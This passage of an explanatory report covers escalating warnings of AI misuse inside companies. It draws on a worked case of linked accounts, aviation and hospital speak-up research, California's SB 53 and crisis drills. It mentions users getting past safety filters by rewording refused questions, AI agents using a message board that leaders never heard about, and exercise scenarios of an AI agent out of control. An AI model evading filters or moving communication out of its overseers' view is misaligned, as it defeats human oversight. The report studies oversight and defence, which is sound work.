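Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a voluntary framework (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic dropped this commitment but did not lower any safeguards already in use. Semafor reports that flexible responses replaced a binary trigger. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its word, and some concluded that no company's safety commitments are worth much.

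Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind, which would be worse for safety. In the formula's terms, it was arguing that a pause by one company has a high C and a low r, since competitors would carry on and most of the expected loss would remain. That may be true, but the point of committing in advance was to stop the company from making this calculation under pressure from competitors, and it gave up its most burdensome promise and kept the others.

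Rewriting a rule can also make it stricter. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its framework, eleven days after invoking it over Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes requiring developers to document a model's safety before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, so an unfinished document would stop the training.

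Outsiders need a way to tell the two kinds of rewrite apart. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four independent evaluators deep access to its models and systems. The evaluators can report whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but the company still writes the rules. OpenAI's November essay called for standards that all leading developers would share, which would make it harder for any developer to cite a competitor as a reason to relax its rules.

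Keller's company faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If executives can cancel the overnight default whenever it is inconvenient, it will fail in the cases that matter. They should be free to overrule it in a present case by making an explicit decision. They should also be free to change it for future cases, with a written reason, but not while a warning is waiting for an answer.

### The finished warning

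The team lead can now put everything on one page. The duty engineer has standing authority to tighten the filters for up to 24 hours.

> **To:** Ruth Keller, head of security
>
> **Copied for information:** David Lam (deputy); legal affairs; policy. Please send Ruth anything you know about these accounts.
>
> **Thursday, 5.30 p.m.**
>
> **Decision needed by 8 p.m. today:** Should we tighten the filters on one hazardous subject while we check five linked accounts? I recommend that we do.
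>
> **Owner:** Ruth, please reply by 6.30 to say whether you accept this case, and tell me in a sentence what you understand the problem to be. If I have not heard from you by then, I will phone David. I remain responsible until one of you accepts.
>
> **If nobody decides by 8 p.m.:** The duty engineer will tighten the filters for up to 24 hours, and will lift them early if tomorrow's search finds a match.
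>
> **What we have seen:** The accounts share a payment card. Over eleven days they have sent about sixty questions on the subject. Six go further than a course would normally require, and one user reworded a question three times after a refusal. We found no target, date or stated plan.
>
> **What it could mean:** Most likely, a study group is sharing a subscription. The accounts were opened just after the start of term, which fits. The other explanation is that several people have divided up the preparation for an attack that could kill many people.
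>
> **How likely an attack is:** We estimate about 2%, or 1 in 50. One reviewer says 1% and the other 5%. The evidence is weak because the figure comes mostly from a rough guess about similar accounts.
>
> **By noon tomorrow:** We will know whether the questions match a published reading list. A match would lower the estimate to nearly zero, and no match would raise it to about 9%.
>
> **Options:**
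>
> - **Wait for the search.** This costs nothing tonight, but leaves the users with normal access until noon.
> - **Tighten the filters now (recommended).** This costs about $140,000 a day, or $2 million if we continue for two weeks. We guess that two weeks would prevent half the harm.
> - **Withdraw the model.** This costs $40 million and might prevent 90% of the harm. At 2%, it is not worth it if an attack would cause a $500 million loss, which is our assumption. If you think the loss could be ten times as large, this becomes the best option.
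>
> I am not asking for a police referral tonight. I will send you the search result by 1 p.m. tomorrow. If there is no match, I will ask you to decide by 5 p.m. whether to keep the filters on and whether to refer the case.

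## What to do when the answer is no or there is no answer

The warning states what happens to the filters if Ruth Keller has not made a decision by 8 p.m. on Thursday. The team lead also has to find out why there is no decision, because phoning a deputy will help if Keller hasn't read the message, but not if she has refused.

### Three outcomes that look the same

Keller may not have read the warning, may have read it without deciding, or may have considered and rejected it. All three can look the same to the reviewers, who see five open accounts and unchanged filters. While OpenAI's e-mail about Medicare was unread, the company could not have told from the lack of a reply whether anyone in Australia was working on it.

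The deadlines in the warning separate the three outcomes, and each calls for a different next step.

| What happened | How the team lead can tell | Next step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the warning | Keller has not accepted the case | Phone David Lam, then the next person on the rota | Start at 6.30 p.m. and allow 15 minutes each |
| Keller read it but has not decided | She accepted the case but chose no option | The duty engineer tightens the filters, and the team lead asks Keller what she is waiting for | 8 p.m. today; go to Keller's manager if she has not decided by 5 p.m. on Friday |
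| Keller rejected it | She refused and gave reasons | Accept the reasons, or challenge them and ask for a second reviewer | Challenge within the hour; second opinion by noon on Friday |

The middle case is the easiest to mishandle, because Keller is taking part and may sound helpful. The filters protect the company overnight, but the duty engineer can keep them on for only 24 hours. If the team lead waits through Friday, the filters will lapse at 8 p.m. without anyone having decided to turn them off. Going to Keller's manager at 5 p.m. leaves three hours to prevent that.

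If Keller says only "no", that is a decision, and the filters stay as they are. But it doesn't show whether Keller weighed the evidence or was just busy, so the team lead should ask for one sentence of reasons within the hour.

### From a hint to a formal challenge

On 13 January 1982 an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* includes part of the cockpit conversation. While the crew waited to leave, the first officer, who was junior to the captain, pointed out icicles, called de-icing "a losing battle" and suggested another check for ice. The captain replied that they would be going in a minute. During the take-off run, the first officer said that an engine reading was "not right". The captain disagreed, and the first officer objected again, then said, "maybe it is". A frozen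 indicator was giving a false reading.

The first officer had noticed both problems and mentioned them repeatedly, but in this exchange he never said that they should stop. Graded assertion is a way to avoid this. The speaker starts with a polite hint and becomes more direct each time the listener fails to respond, moving to a plain statement and then to a formal challenge.

To study how pilots handle such moments, Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, gave 157 US airline pilots eight written incidents in which the other pilot was making a mistake and asked them to write down exactly what they would say. They sorted the requests into six kinds, listed here from least to most direct, each with an equivalent for the linked accounts.

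| Kind of request | A pilot's version | The team lead's version |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "Some of these questions are odd." |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I would be happier with tighter filters." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "What would you like to do about the filters?" |
| Suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's tighten the filters." |
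| Obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need to tighten the filters by 8 p.m." |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Tighten the filters." |

Captains mostly gave commands and first officers mostly hinted, each about three times as often as the other group. When the danger was high, commands, obligation statements and suggestions rose from 24% to 47% of first officers' requests, but hints were still the kind they used most. Rank mattered more than gender. The gap between captains and first officers was similar but smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries.

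First officers favoured a different approach from the one that pilots rated most effective in a further study. The 63 pilots imagined that they had just made the mistake themselves, and rated how effective each request would be. Captains and first officers both rated obligation statements above commands, even in dangerous situations. They also rated requests higher when a reason came with them, and found these just as direct as requests without one.

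These are opinions about imagined conversations, and Fischer and Orasanu told the pilots that an effective request should keep relations in the crew good, which biased the ratings against commands. Captains also rated hints fairly highly, perhaps partly because hints are easy to ignore. Earlier research that Fischer cites found that captains were in practice less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect.

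For the team lead, the best opening is an obligation statement with a reason. "We need to tighten the filters by 8 p.m., because we can't check the reading lists until tomorrow" makes the needed action clear to Keller without giving her an order. A written warning should start this way, since Keller can't see the writer's face and may not open a second message in time.

### The two-challenge rule

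Someone whose objection has been rejected or ignored needs to know when to stop objecting and do something else. Guttman, in *Video Transcript*, traces one answer to an army aviation manual. A crew member who sees an unsafe action calls it out, and repeats the call if there is no response. If there is still no response, the crew member may take over the other person's critical duties.

Hospitals have adopted a milder version. *Tool*, guidance from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), makes staff responsible for voicing a concern at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, they go to a supervisor and then further up, and tell the whole team. The person they challenge must acknowledge the concern. The agency advises reserving the rule for cases where someone may be at high risk of harm.

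The army's version deals with silence, while the hospital's also deals with refusal. The team lead needs a plan for both. The overnight default already covers Keller's silence. If Keller refuses, the team lead should take the question to someone with more authority and not change the filters herself. An employee who overrode a considered refusal would be replacing Keller's judgement with her own, and she might be wrong.

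Simulations give the two-challenge rule some support. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) gave 40 trainee anaesthetists chances to challenge questionable decisions in a simulated operating theatre, then taught them the rule and tested them again. The second time, the trainees challenged senior anaesthetists and surgeons more often and more effectively, but their challenges to nurses did not improve. O’Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in a systematic review of programmes that encourage health workers to speak up, report that Pian-Smith and colleagues had told the trainees to expect such chances and were surprised that they did not score higher. Raemer and colleagues later ran a similar workshop for anaesthetists and found no statistically significant improvement. Only 25% of participants spoke up to a fellow anaesthetist. Results across the 14 programmes in the review were mixed.

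The person in charge seems to make a larger difference. *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014) describes a randomised trial with 55 medical students who assisted at a simulated operation. The surgeon told them to cut tissue without burning it first, which they knew was a mistake. Among students whose surgeon had said things like "Your opinion is important", 82% questioned the instruction and did not cut, compared with 30% of those whose surgeon had told them to do as he said and save their questions.

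Leaders may not realise how open to challenge they seem to their staff. *Poor resident-attending intraoperative communication may compromise patient safety* reports a survey at one teaching hospital in which all 23 senior surgeons said they encouraged trainees to question their decisions, but only 55% of the 38 trainees agreed. Pack, Columbus and colleagues argue that research on speaking up has put too much of the responsibility on junior staff and too little on the people they have to challenge.

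Tact can work when everyone is in the same room and can see whether the message has got through. *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm* describes simulations in which an obstetrician deliberately made errors while working with other maternity staff. The junior members relied mainly on indirect challenges to protect the patient. Tact is riskier in an e-mail to an executive who is at home.

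A second challenge should add something to the first. If the team lead only repeats that she is worried, Keller has no new reason to change her mind. The team lead should say which part of Keller's reasoning she disputes, which she can do only if Keller has explained the decision.

### What a recorded refusal contains

A recorded refusal states the decision, who made it, the reasons, and the new fact that would reopen it. Keller could write one in five minutes:

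> **Ruth Keller, head of security, Thursday, 7.40 p.m.:** I have decided that we will not tighten the filters tonight. The case stays open. The duty engineer tells me that users can get round the filters by rewording their questions. I think the filters would prevent about 10% of the harm, not half. At a 2% chance of an attack, that does not justify spending $2 million. I will reconsider the decision if tomorrow's search finds no match, a sixth account uses the payment card, or any of the users mentions a target or a date.

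Keller has rejected a measure but not the warning, which a bare "no" would not have made clear. Her reasoning is also consistent. If the filters prevent only 10% of a $500 million loss, their action threshold is 2 ÷ (0.1 × 500), or 4%. The reviewers' estimate of 2% is below that threshold, but it would rise to 9% if the search found no match, so Keller is right to name that result as a reason to reopen the case.

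The team lead can also use the record to find what might change the decision. One reviewer puts the chance of an attack at 5%. Using that estimate made no difference when the threshold was 0.8%, but it would now reverse the decision. She can ask the two reviewers to explain their figures to each other, and ask a second engineer to test the filters with some reworded questions. She can also propose a smaller step for tonight, such as having a reviewer read new messages from the five accounts as they arrive.

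Some managers will hesitate to write any of this down because a plaintiff's lawyer could read it aloud after an attack. But the warning is already in writing, so without a record of the refusal, the lawyer would have the warning and no explanation of why nobody acted. Keller's note shows what she knew at 7.40 p.m., which protects her from people who judge her by what happened later. It also protects the team lead, since nobody can claim afterwards that she failed to report the accounts or agreed to leave the filters alone. A note of this length could have settled the dispute over who made the Tumbler Ridge referral decision.

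A condition for reopening the case is useful only if somebody checks whether it has been met. A named reviewer should watch for a sixth account, and the company's systems should show Keller's note to anyone who looks up the payment card.

### Routes past a refusing manager

If Keller's reasons are unsound and she rejects the second challenge, the team lead can go to several other people. The best choice depends on what the disagreement is about.

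A dispute over facts, such as how well the filters work, can go to a second reviewer who has not seen Keller's verdict and can usually answer within a day. A safety committee is better suited to a dispute over priorities, because it can weigh security against lost business and overrule one department. Many committees meet monthly, so one that hears urgent appeals needs a member on call who can order an interim measure.

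The board of directors can overrule the chief executive, but it is poorly suited to judging sixty questions about a hazardous subject. It is the right body to inform if executives keep rejecting one kind of warning, or if the person who rejected a warning stands to gain from doing so.

A dissent channel lets staff send an objection to senior leaders without their manager's approval. The US State Department has had one since 1971, and its policy planning staff must arrange a reply. In July 2021, 23 employees at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read their message, and Kabul fell about a month after they sent it. The channel got the warning to him quickly, but it could not ensure that the department would act fast enough.

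A regulator can investigate the company and force it to act. But reporting to a regulator discloses more than any other route, and the regulator may know less about the case than anyone inside the company. This route should usually come last, unless the law requires a report or the company's leaders are the problem. The team lead does not have to try every route in order. She should skip anyone who took part in the refusal or who could not answer before the harm might occur.

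### California's anonymous channel

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has required the largest AI developers since January 2026 to provide one of these routes, a reasonable internal process through which certain employees can report anonymously. To use it, an employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules.

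Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive that report under this rule.

Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies and found that staff hold back when the danger is ambiguous, when they fear reprisals and when they expect that nothing will be done. The monthly updates address the last of these reasons, since they at least show whether anyone is acting.

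The timetable is far too slow for the linked accounts. If the team lead used the channel on Thursday night, she might wait a month for her first update, and the directors might not see the report for three months. The channel is better suited to an ongoing problem, such as a company that keeps running tests without monitoring them.

The act also covers fewer people and dangers than it first appears to. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies often use contractors to review conversations, but lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law applies only to people whose employment contracts come under Californian law. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information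 that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. If the five users' questions come from a university syllabus, much of what the chatbot told them may fall under that exception.

Employees have a stronger legal position when a company breaks its own published safety framework. SB 53 makes this a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, and LawAI notes that whistleblower protections then cover any employee who reports it. If a company includes its rule for escalating warnings in that framework, its staff therefore have a legal right to complain when executives ignore the rule.

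There seem to be no public figures on how often AI companies' staff use internal reporting channels. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The best-known warnings inside OpenAI, including the e-mails about monitoring, went straight to executives. Employees may have preferred this because it was faster or because they did not trust the formal channels.

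From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must produce a yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary will not cover reports that stay inside companies, so a low number of reports could mean either that internal channels work well or that staff are afraid to use any channel.

### The duty of officers to pass red flags upward

Keller may have a legal duty to pass a serious warning upward. In January 2023 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about companies incorporated in that state, ruled that corporate officers have a duty of oversight, as directors do. McDonald's shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to stay informed about their own area and report red flags to their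 superiors or the board. Officers are usually responsible only for their own area, but they might also have to speak up about a sufficiently glaring red flag elsewhere.

The ruling matters to AI companies because Anthropic and OpenAI's main business are both incorporated in Delaware, but it exposes few officers to liability. Shareholders have to show bad faith, for example that an officer knew about a red flag and deliberately ignored it. Even severe carelessness is not enough. The court initially let the claim against Fairhurst proceed, partly because of allegations that he had harassed employees himself. In March 2023 it dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because the shareholders could no longer show why they, rather than the board, should bring it.

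One report with a 2% chance of being right is unlikely to count as a red flag that Keller must take to the board. An officer who weighs a warning and writes down honest reasons for refusing it is not acting in bad faith. Dismissing a string of similar warnings without explanation would look much worse, so the duty gives her a personal reason to record refusals and to tell her superiors about a pattern. It probably doesn't apply to the team lead, who is not a corporate officer.

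### What it costs to go over a manager's head

The most obvious risk is retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, later said that he had shared a memo about weak security with board members, and that the company gave this as a major reason for firing him. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who hear such a story may decide not to write a memo.

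SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. A court can also order a temporary halt to the punishment, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees into silence. A manager can still leave the employee out of meetings, though, and anonymity offers little protection when only two reviewers and a team lead have seen the evidence.

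Repeated appeals can also damage the team lead's credibility. Suppose Keller refuses 15 warnings in a year, each with a 2% chance of being real, and the team lead appeals against every refusal. There is a 74% chance that all 15 are harmless (0.98¹⁵), which would make her look as if she is always wrong. If she appeals only against the three refusals with the weakest reasons, the chance that all three are harmless is 94%. Appealing selectively takes less of everyone's time, but it will not give her a better record of catching attackers. The company should judge her appeals by whether they exposed a mistake in the reasoning, which it can check within days.

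Each appeal also reduces the five users' privacy, because more people see their conversations. A second engineer needs no account details to test the filters with a few reworded questions. A safety committee needs to know that five accounts share a payment card, but not whose card it is. Names should leave the company only through a formal referral. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general and federal authorities but does not mention local police. A team lead who phoned the police herself with the five names could expose five students to an investigation and might not have the act's protection.

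## Testing whether warnings get through

So far, the company with the five linked accounts has only a written procedure, with a reporting threshold, a named owner, an overnight default and a way to appeal. OpenAI also had a procedure for security incidents in July 2026, but its leaders still did not hear about the agents' message board. Real attacks are too rare to reveal such gaps in time, so the company has to look for them by measuring how it handles everyday warnings and by planting test warnings.

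### Measures and how people game them

Five simple measures cover most of the steps between the first report and the decision. Staff can improve their results on every measure without handling warnings any better.

| Measure | How to game it | A stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Send automatic replies, or "Thanks, noted" | Count only replies that restate the problem |
| Time to decision | Refuse quickly, or start the clock late | Start the clock when someone first saw the evidence, and have an outsider read a sample of the reasons |
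| Share of warnings with a named owner | Put the same busy executive's name on everything | Count only owners who accepted the case |
| False alarms | Escalate less, or leave doubtful cases "unresolved" | Publish the number of escalations and unresolved cases beside it |
| Known misses | Avoid looking for them | Publish how many dismissed cases someone re-examined |

The measured delay can vary greatly depending on when timing starts. Services Australia confirmed the Medicare flaw about four days after its staff opened OpenAI's e-mail, which seems reasonable, but at least 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach. Each organisation will tend to measure only its own part, so somebody has to time the whole process.

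The average time to acknowledgement can hide warnings that were missed entirely. Suppose executives acknowledge 19 of 20 warnings within ten minutes and never open the twentieth. The average is still under ten minutes, because the unopened warning has no acknowledgement time to include. A count of warnings not acknowledged by their deadline would include it.

Managers should read the figures for false alarms and known misses together. A reviewer who escalates nothing raises no false alarms, and will have no known misses until a missed case hurts somebody. Managers should also keep these figures out of bonuses and appraisals, so that staff have less reason to make them look better.

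### A drill with a planted report

In a drill, the organisers know the truth about a warning from the start, which they almost never know in ordinary work. Suppose a company appoints a drill director from outside the security department and a lawyer who can stop the drill at any time. Staff know there will be drills this year but not when.

The director first writes a report that fits two explanations. It might describe four new accounts at one office address, all asking about a hazardous subject. She also prepares what staff will find if they investigate, such as a website for a plausible employer. These findings should point to an attack in some drills and to honest work in others. If every planted report turned out to be an attack, staff would learn to escalate anything that looked like a drill, and the drills would be a poor test of their judgement. The director also writes down in advance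 what she would count as good handling, for example assigning an owner within an hour and reaching a decision by the evening.

She then puts the report in a reviewer's queue, where a real report would arrive. Giving it directly to Ruth Keller, the head of security, would skip the steps at which several of the 2026 warnings lost their meaning.

An observer at each handover keeps a copy of the message, notes the time and records how the recipient describes the problem, but does not help. The observers have a list of perhaps ten facts from the original report, including the harmless explanation and the estimated odds, and they count how many remain after each handover. If the team lead receives all ten, Keller seven and the chief executive three, the company knows which summaries to work on. The director can make later drills harder by asking Keller to switch off her phone, or by sending new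 evidence after someone has closed the case.

The drill must not cause real harm. Tightening the filters for every user would be expensive, so the director intercepts any order to do so and records when it came. She does the same with any call to the police. The lawyer ends the drill if a real emergency needs the same people. Staff may also dismiss a real warning as another drill, so they need a firm instruction to treat every report as real until the director tells them otherwise.

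The review should take place within a day, while people still remember what they thought. Before any discussion, each participant writes down what they knew, who they believed was in charge and what they believed the others were doing. The last answer is often impossible to recover from e-mails. For example, Keller may have thought the reviewers were still checking the accounts, while the reviewers were waiting for her. Her deputy, David Lam, may have assumed both were busy with it. Nobody would have been working on the case, even though all the timestamps could look normal.

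A company can also use drills to compare two ways of writing a warning. It could send half of its managers "Some concerning activity" and the other half the full page, then see who acts. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for analysts who look for coordinated deception online. Its exercise starts with an ambiguous trigger and adds evidence in stages. At each stage, participants state their confidence, recommend a response and say what evidence would change their assessment. So far, this is only a design, and there are no results.

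Many organisations will start with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an invented crisis. The Australian government's *Test your scenario facilitator guide* (2026) offers ready-made exercises for staff with no technical background, covering problems such as unclear accountability. A discussion can reveal that two departments each expect the other to call the police. It would probably not have revealed that Services Australia opened its tip-off inbox only once a day, because everyone at the table would have assumed that somebody read it. A test message sent overnight would have revealed this by the next afternoon.

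### AI crisis exercises

Most published AI exercises are tabletops for senior officials. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in one RAND series over about a year. Reports on these and similar exercises describe how officials reason about an unclear threat, but contain little about whether a warning would have reached them.

The clearest result on early warnings comes from three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The ministers had no agreed rule for when such attacks became a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.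 They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they depended on its developer's account. Services Australia was in a similar position in September 2026.

In another RAND scenario, players advised the US president after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs. In the first half, RAND did not tell players who was responsible. Some players suspected China and wanted to prepare for war, while others suspected an AI agent out of control and wanted China's help to contain it. These responses were incompatible, so players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting military networks and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

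This is close to the idea of an interim measure, although "no-regret" overstates it, because the players said that their emergency actions would have large side effects that they could not estimate. Uncertainty about further attacks also made them favour more aggressive action, whereas real executives often respond to uncertainty by waiting. The setting may explain the difference. Players know that they have come to deal with a crisis, and in this one people had already died. On an ordinary Thursday, Keller has neither reason to take a doubtful report seriously. The players also differed from a real cabinet. By the report's count, 33 of the 50 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, and 15 of those 33 were junior.

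The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that more closely resembled an ambiguous warning. Participants in Washington received unclear intelligence that an AI laboratory might have lost control of a system, and had to decide how much to believe it. One attendee said afterwards that no plan or manual existed for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The institute published no measurements of how the teams performed.

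Exercises on biological threats have tended to begin after the warning stage. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, describe one at the Munich Security Conference that opened with 54,712 cases of an engineered virus and 821 deaths. The 14 participants never had to decide whether a vague report deserved attention. The fictional attackers had posed as a biotechnology start-up to buy equipment and synthetic DNA, so the exercise could easily have tested this by beginning with one odd order from that start-up. Participants would then have faced much the same problem as with the linked accounts.

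*Infinite Potential*, a later RAND report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten exercises about viruses made with AI, with 119 participants. Participants ranked biological surveillance and early warning systems as the capability they needed most. Such systems would help with detection, but not with the handovers that follow it.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals have the best measurements of whether urgent warnings work, because patients deteriorate often and the outcome is usually known within days. They also have the same difficulty with rank. *Rapid response systems*, a review of emergency care on hospital wards, explains that staff pass problems up through levels of seniority, which can take hours or days even when a patient needs help at once.

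One remedy is a standard format for the telephone call. SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation, as *Patient safety in elderly hip fracture patients* sets out. The caller says what is happening now, gives the relevant history, explains what she thinks is wrong and asks for something specific. If Keller had not replied by 6.30, the team lead could have used the same order in a call to her deputy:

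> David, I have a possible misuse case and Ruth hasn't answered, so I need you to take it. Five accounts that share a payment card have asked about sixty questions on one hazardous subject in eleven days. It is probably coursework, but we think there is about a 2% chance that they are preparing an attack that could kill many people. I recommend that we tighten the filters by 8 p.m. Will you take the case, and can you tell me what you've understood?

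De Meester and colleagues (2013), in *SBAR improves nurse-physician communication and reduces unexpected death*, trained nurses on 16 wards of a Belgian hospital to use the SBAR format when a patient was getting worse. They compared a total of about 37,000 admissions from before and after the training. Unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned admissions to intensive care rose, probably because doctors responded sooner and moved more patients while there was still time.

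The fall in deaths is large but based on few cases: from about 18 to about 6, if the two periods had similar numbers of admissions. The study had no comparison hospital, so some other change during those months could have contributed. The training also changed habits only partly. The share of patients' records that contained all four SBAR elements before a serious event rose from 4% to 35% after the training.

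*Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 11 studies that measured 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, six did not change significantly, and one got worse. The other 11 appeared to improve, but the researchers reported no statistical test for them. Müller and colleagues found moderate evidence that SBAR makes patients safer, especially when used in telephone calls, but said there was a lack of good research. Six years later, *Intrahospital Handovers before and after the Implementation of ISBAR Communication*, a study of a close variant, concluded that well-run clinical trials of handover tools were still needed.

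Staff can also come to treat completing a form as the goal. *Which acute deterioration tools are used in long-term care facilities* describes a comparison of two American nursing homes, one using standard SBAR and the other a customised version. Staff at the first home used their form for 43% of reported communications, compared with 9% at the second, but the two homes sent similar shares of residents to hospital. Staff regarded the form as "an expectation of management". Two homes are too few to prove much, but a company that measured only completed forms would have ranked the first home far higher.

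Another remedy is a rule that tells staff when to call an emergency team, without asking a senior doctor first. The MERIT trial, whose disappointing main result was discussed earlier in connection with false alarms, tested such a rule (Hillman and colleagues, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). The trial assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a team with written criteria for calling it, such as abnormal breathing or blood pressure, and 11 to carry on as before. The first group spent four months educating staff before a six-month test, according to a later reanalysis, *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams*.

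Calls for an emergency team reached 8.7 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new rule and 3.1 in the others. The combined rate of serious events was 5.3 per 1,000 with the rule and 5.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff often did not follow the rule. They had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

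Many of these patients' doctors may still have sought help in another way. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, states that in both groups of hospitals, staff referred to intensive care teams about 90% of the patients who met the criteria. The two figures are compatible if staff consulted intensive care doctors through their usual contacts instead of calling the emergency number. Similarly, an AI company that counted only formal escalations could wrongly conclude that reviewers were silent when they were sending Keller private messages.

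MERIT does not show that calling rules are useless. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* argues that the trial had too few hospitals to detect a benefit, given how much they differed. That study found lower long-term mortality among surgical patients at one hospital, where staff had prepared for 12 months and called the team 5.6 times as often as in MERIT. It had no randomised comparison, so it is weaker evidence about cause. In MERIT, every unplanned admission to intensive care also counted as a failure. In the Belgian study, these admissions rose as unexpected deaths fell, so warnings that worked could have made MERIT's results look worse.

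### From hospital wards to rare threats

Two findings should carry over to AI companies. Written criteria change behaviour less than the people who write them expect, so staff also need practice. Callers are more likely to include what the listener needs if they follow a standard order that ends in a request. The second finding depends on how people talk under pressure, which probably varies little between a hospital ward and an office. Observers in a drill could adapt *SBAR-LA*, a short rubric that instructors use to score students' reports.

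The size of the benefit in hospitals does not carry over to warnings of AI misuse. A nurse who calls a doctor can see that the patient is unwell, but most alarming conversations with a chatbot come from people who pose no danger. An attacker might also reword his questions to avoid meeting the criteria for a warning, whereas patients do not disguise their symptoms.

An AI company cannot check its results the way a hospital can, either. Suppose it misses four real threats a year, which would be a terrible record, and a new report format cuts this to two. By a standard calculation, it would need about twelve years of records before the change and twelve after to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Even that assumes every missed threat is eventually discovered. The company therefore has to judge itself mainly on whether reports arrive intact and on time, and rely on weaker evidence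 that this prevents harm.

### Hindsight and inevitable failure

There are good reasons to expect only modest gains from all this. The first is that organisations draw their lessons from cases whose outcomes they already know. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Readers who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57%, although he had asked them to judge from the description alone. Readers told of a different outcome raised their estimate for that outcome. Being told an outcome also changed which facts in the description readers considered relevant.

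In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They could not, and did not realise how much the outcome had influenced them. Telling people to avoid hindsight is therefore a weak precaution. Keeping the outcome from the people who judge the decision works better. After a drill, the observers can grade Keller's decision before the director reveals whether the planted threat was real. After a real incident, an outside reviewer could read the file as it stood on the day, mixed with files from several similar cases that came to nothing.

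Richard Betts, an American political scientist, raised a more general objection in *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* (1978). Leaders often hear a correct warning and dismiss it, so better analysis alone cannot prevent disasters. The usual remedies either take more time than leaders have or replace one error with another. Analysts who always present the worst case miss fewer attacks but cause needless and costly alarms, and leaders stop listening. Colleagues may discount objections from someone appointed to argue against the majority, because objecting is that person's job. When several departments argue their own views before a leader, she hears more evidence but can also choose whichever view suits her.

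Each of these trade-offs could apply to Keller's company. A second reviewer catches some mistakes but delays the decision, and a strict default stops more attacks but interrupts more students. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) describes the paradox in Betts's work that major failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always exist beforehand, which encourages people to look for ways to use them.

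Betts is persuasive about remedies that change how readily people believe a warning, because fewer misses then usually mean more false alarms. His argument is weaker for simple breakdowns, such as a telephone number that nobody answers. Fixing that adds little work and doesn't make anyone more credulous. Even if some failures are inevitable, there can be fewer of them. Accepting more false alarms to reduce misses may also be worthwhile, as it was with the overnight filters at an estimate of 2%, provided the company knows roughly what it is giving up.

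### A log of every warning

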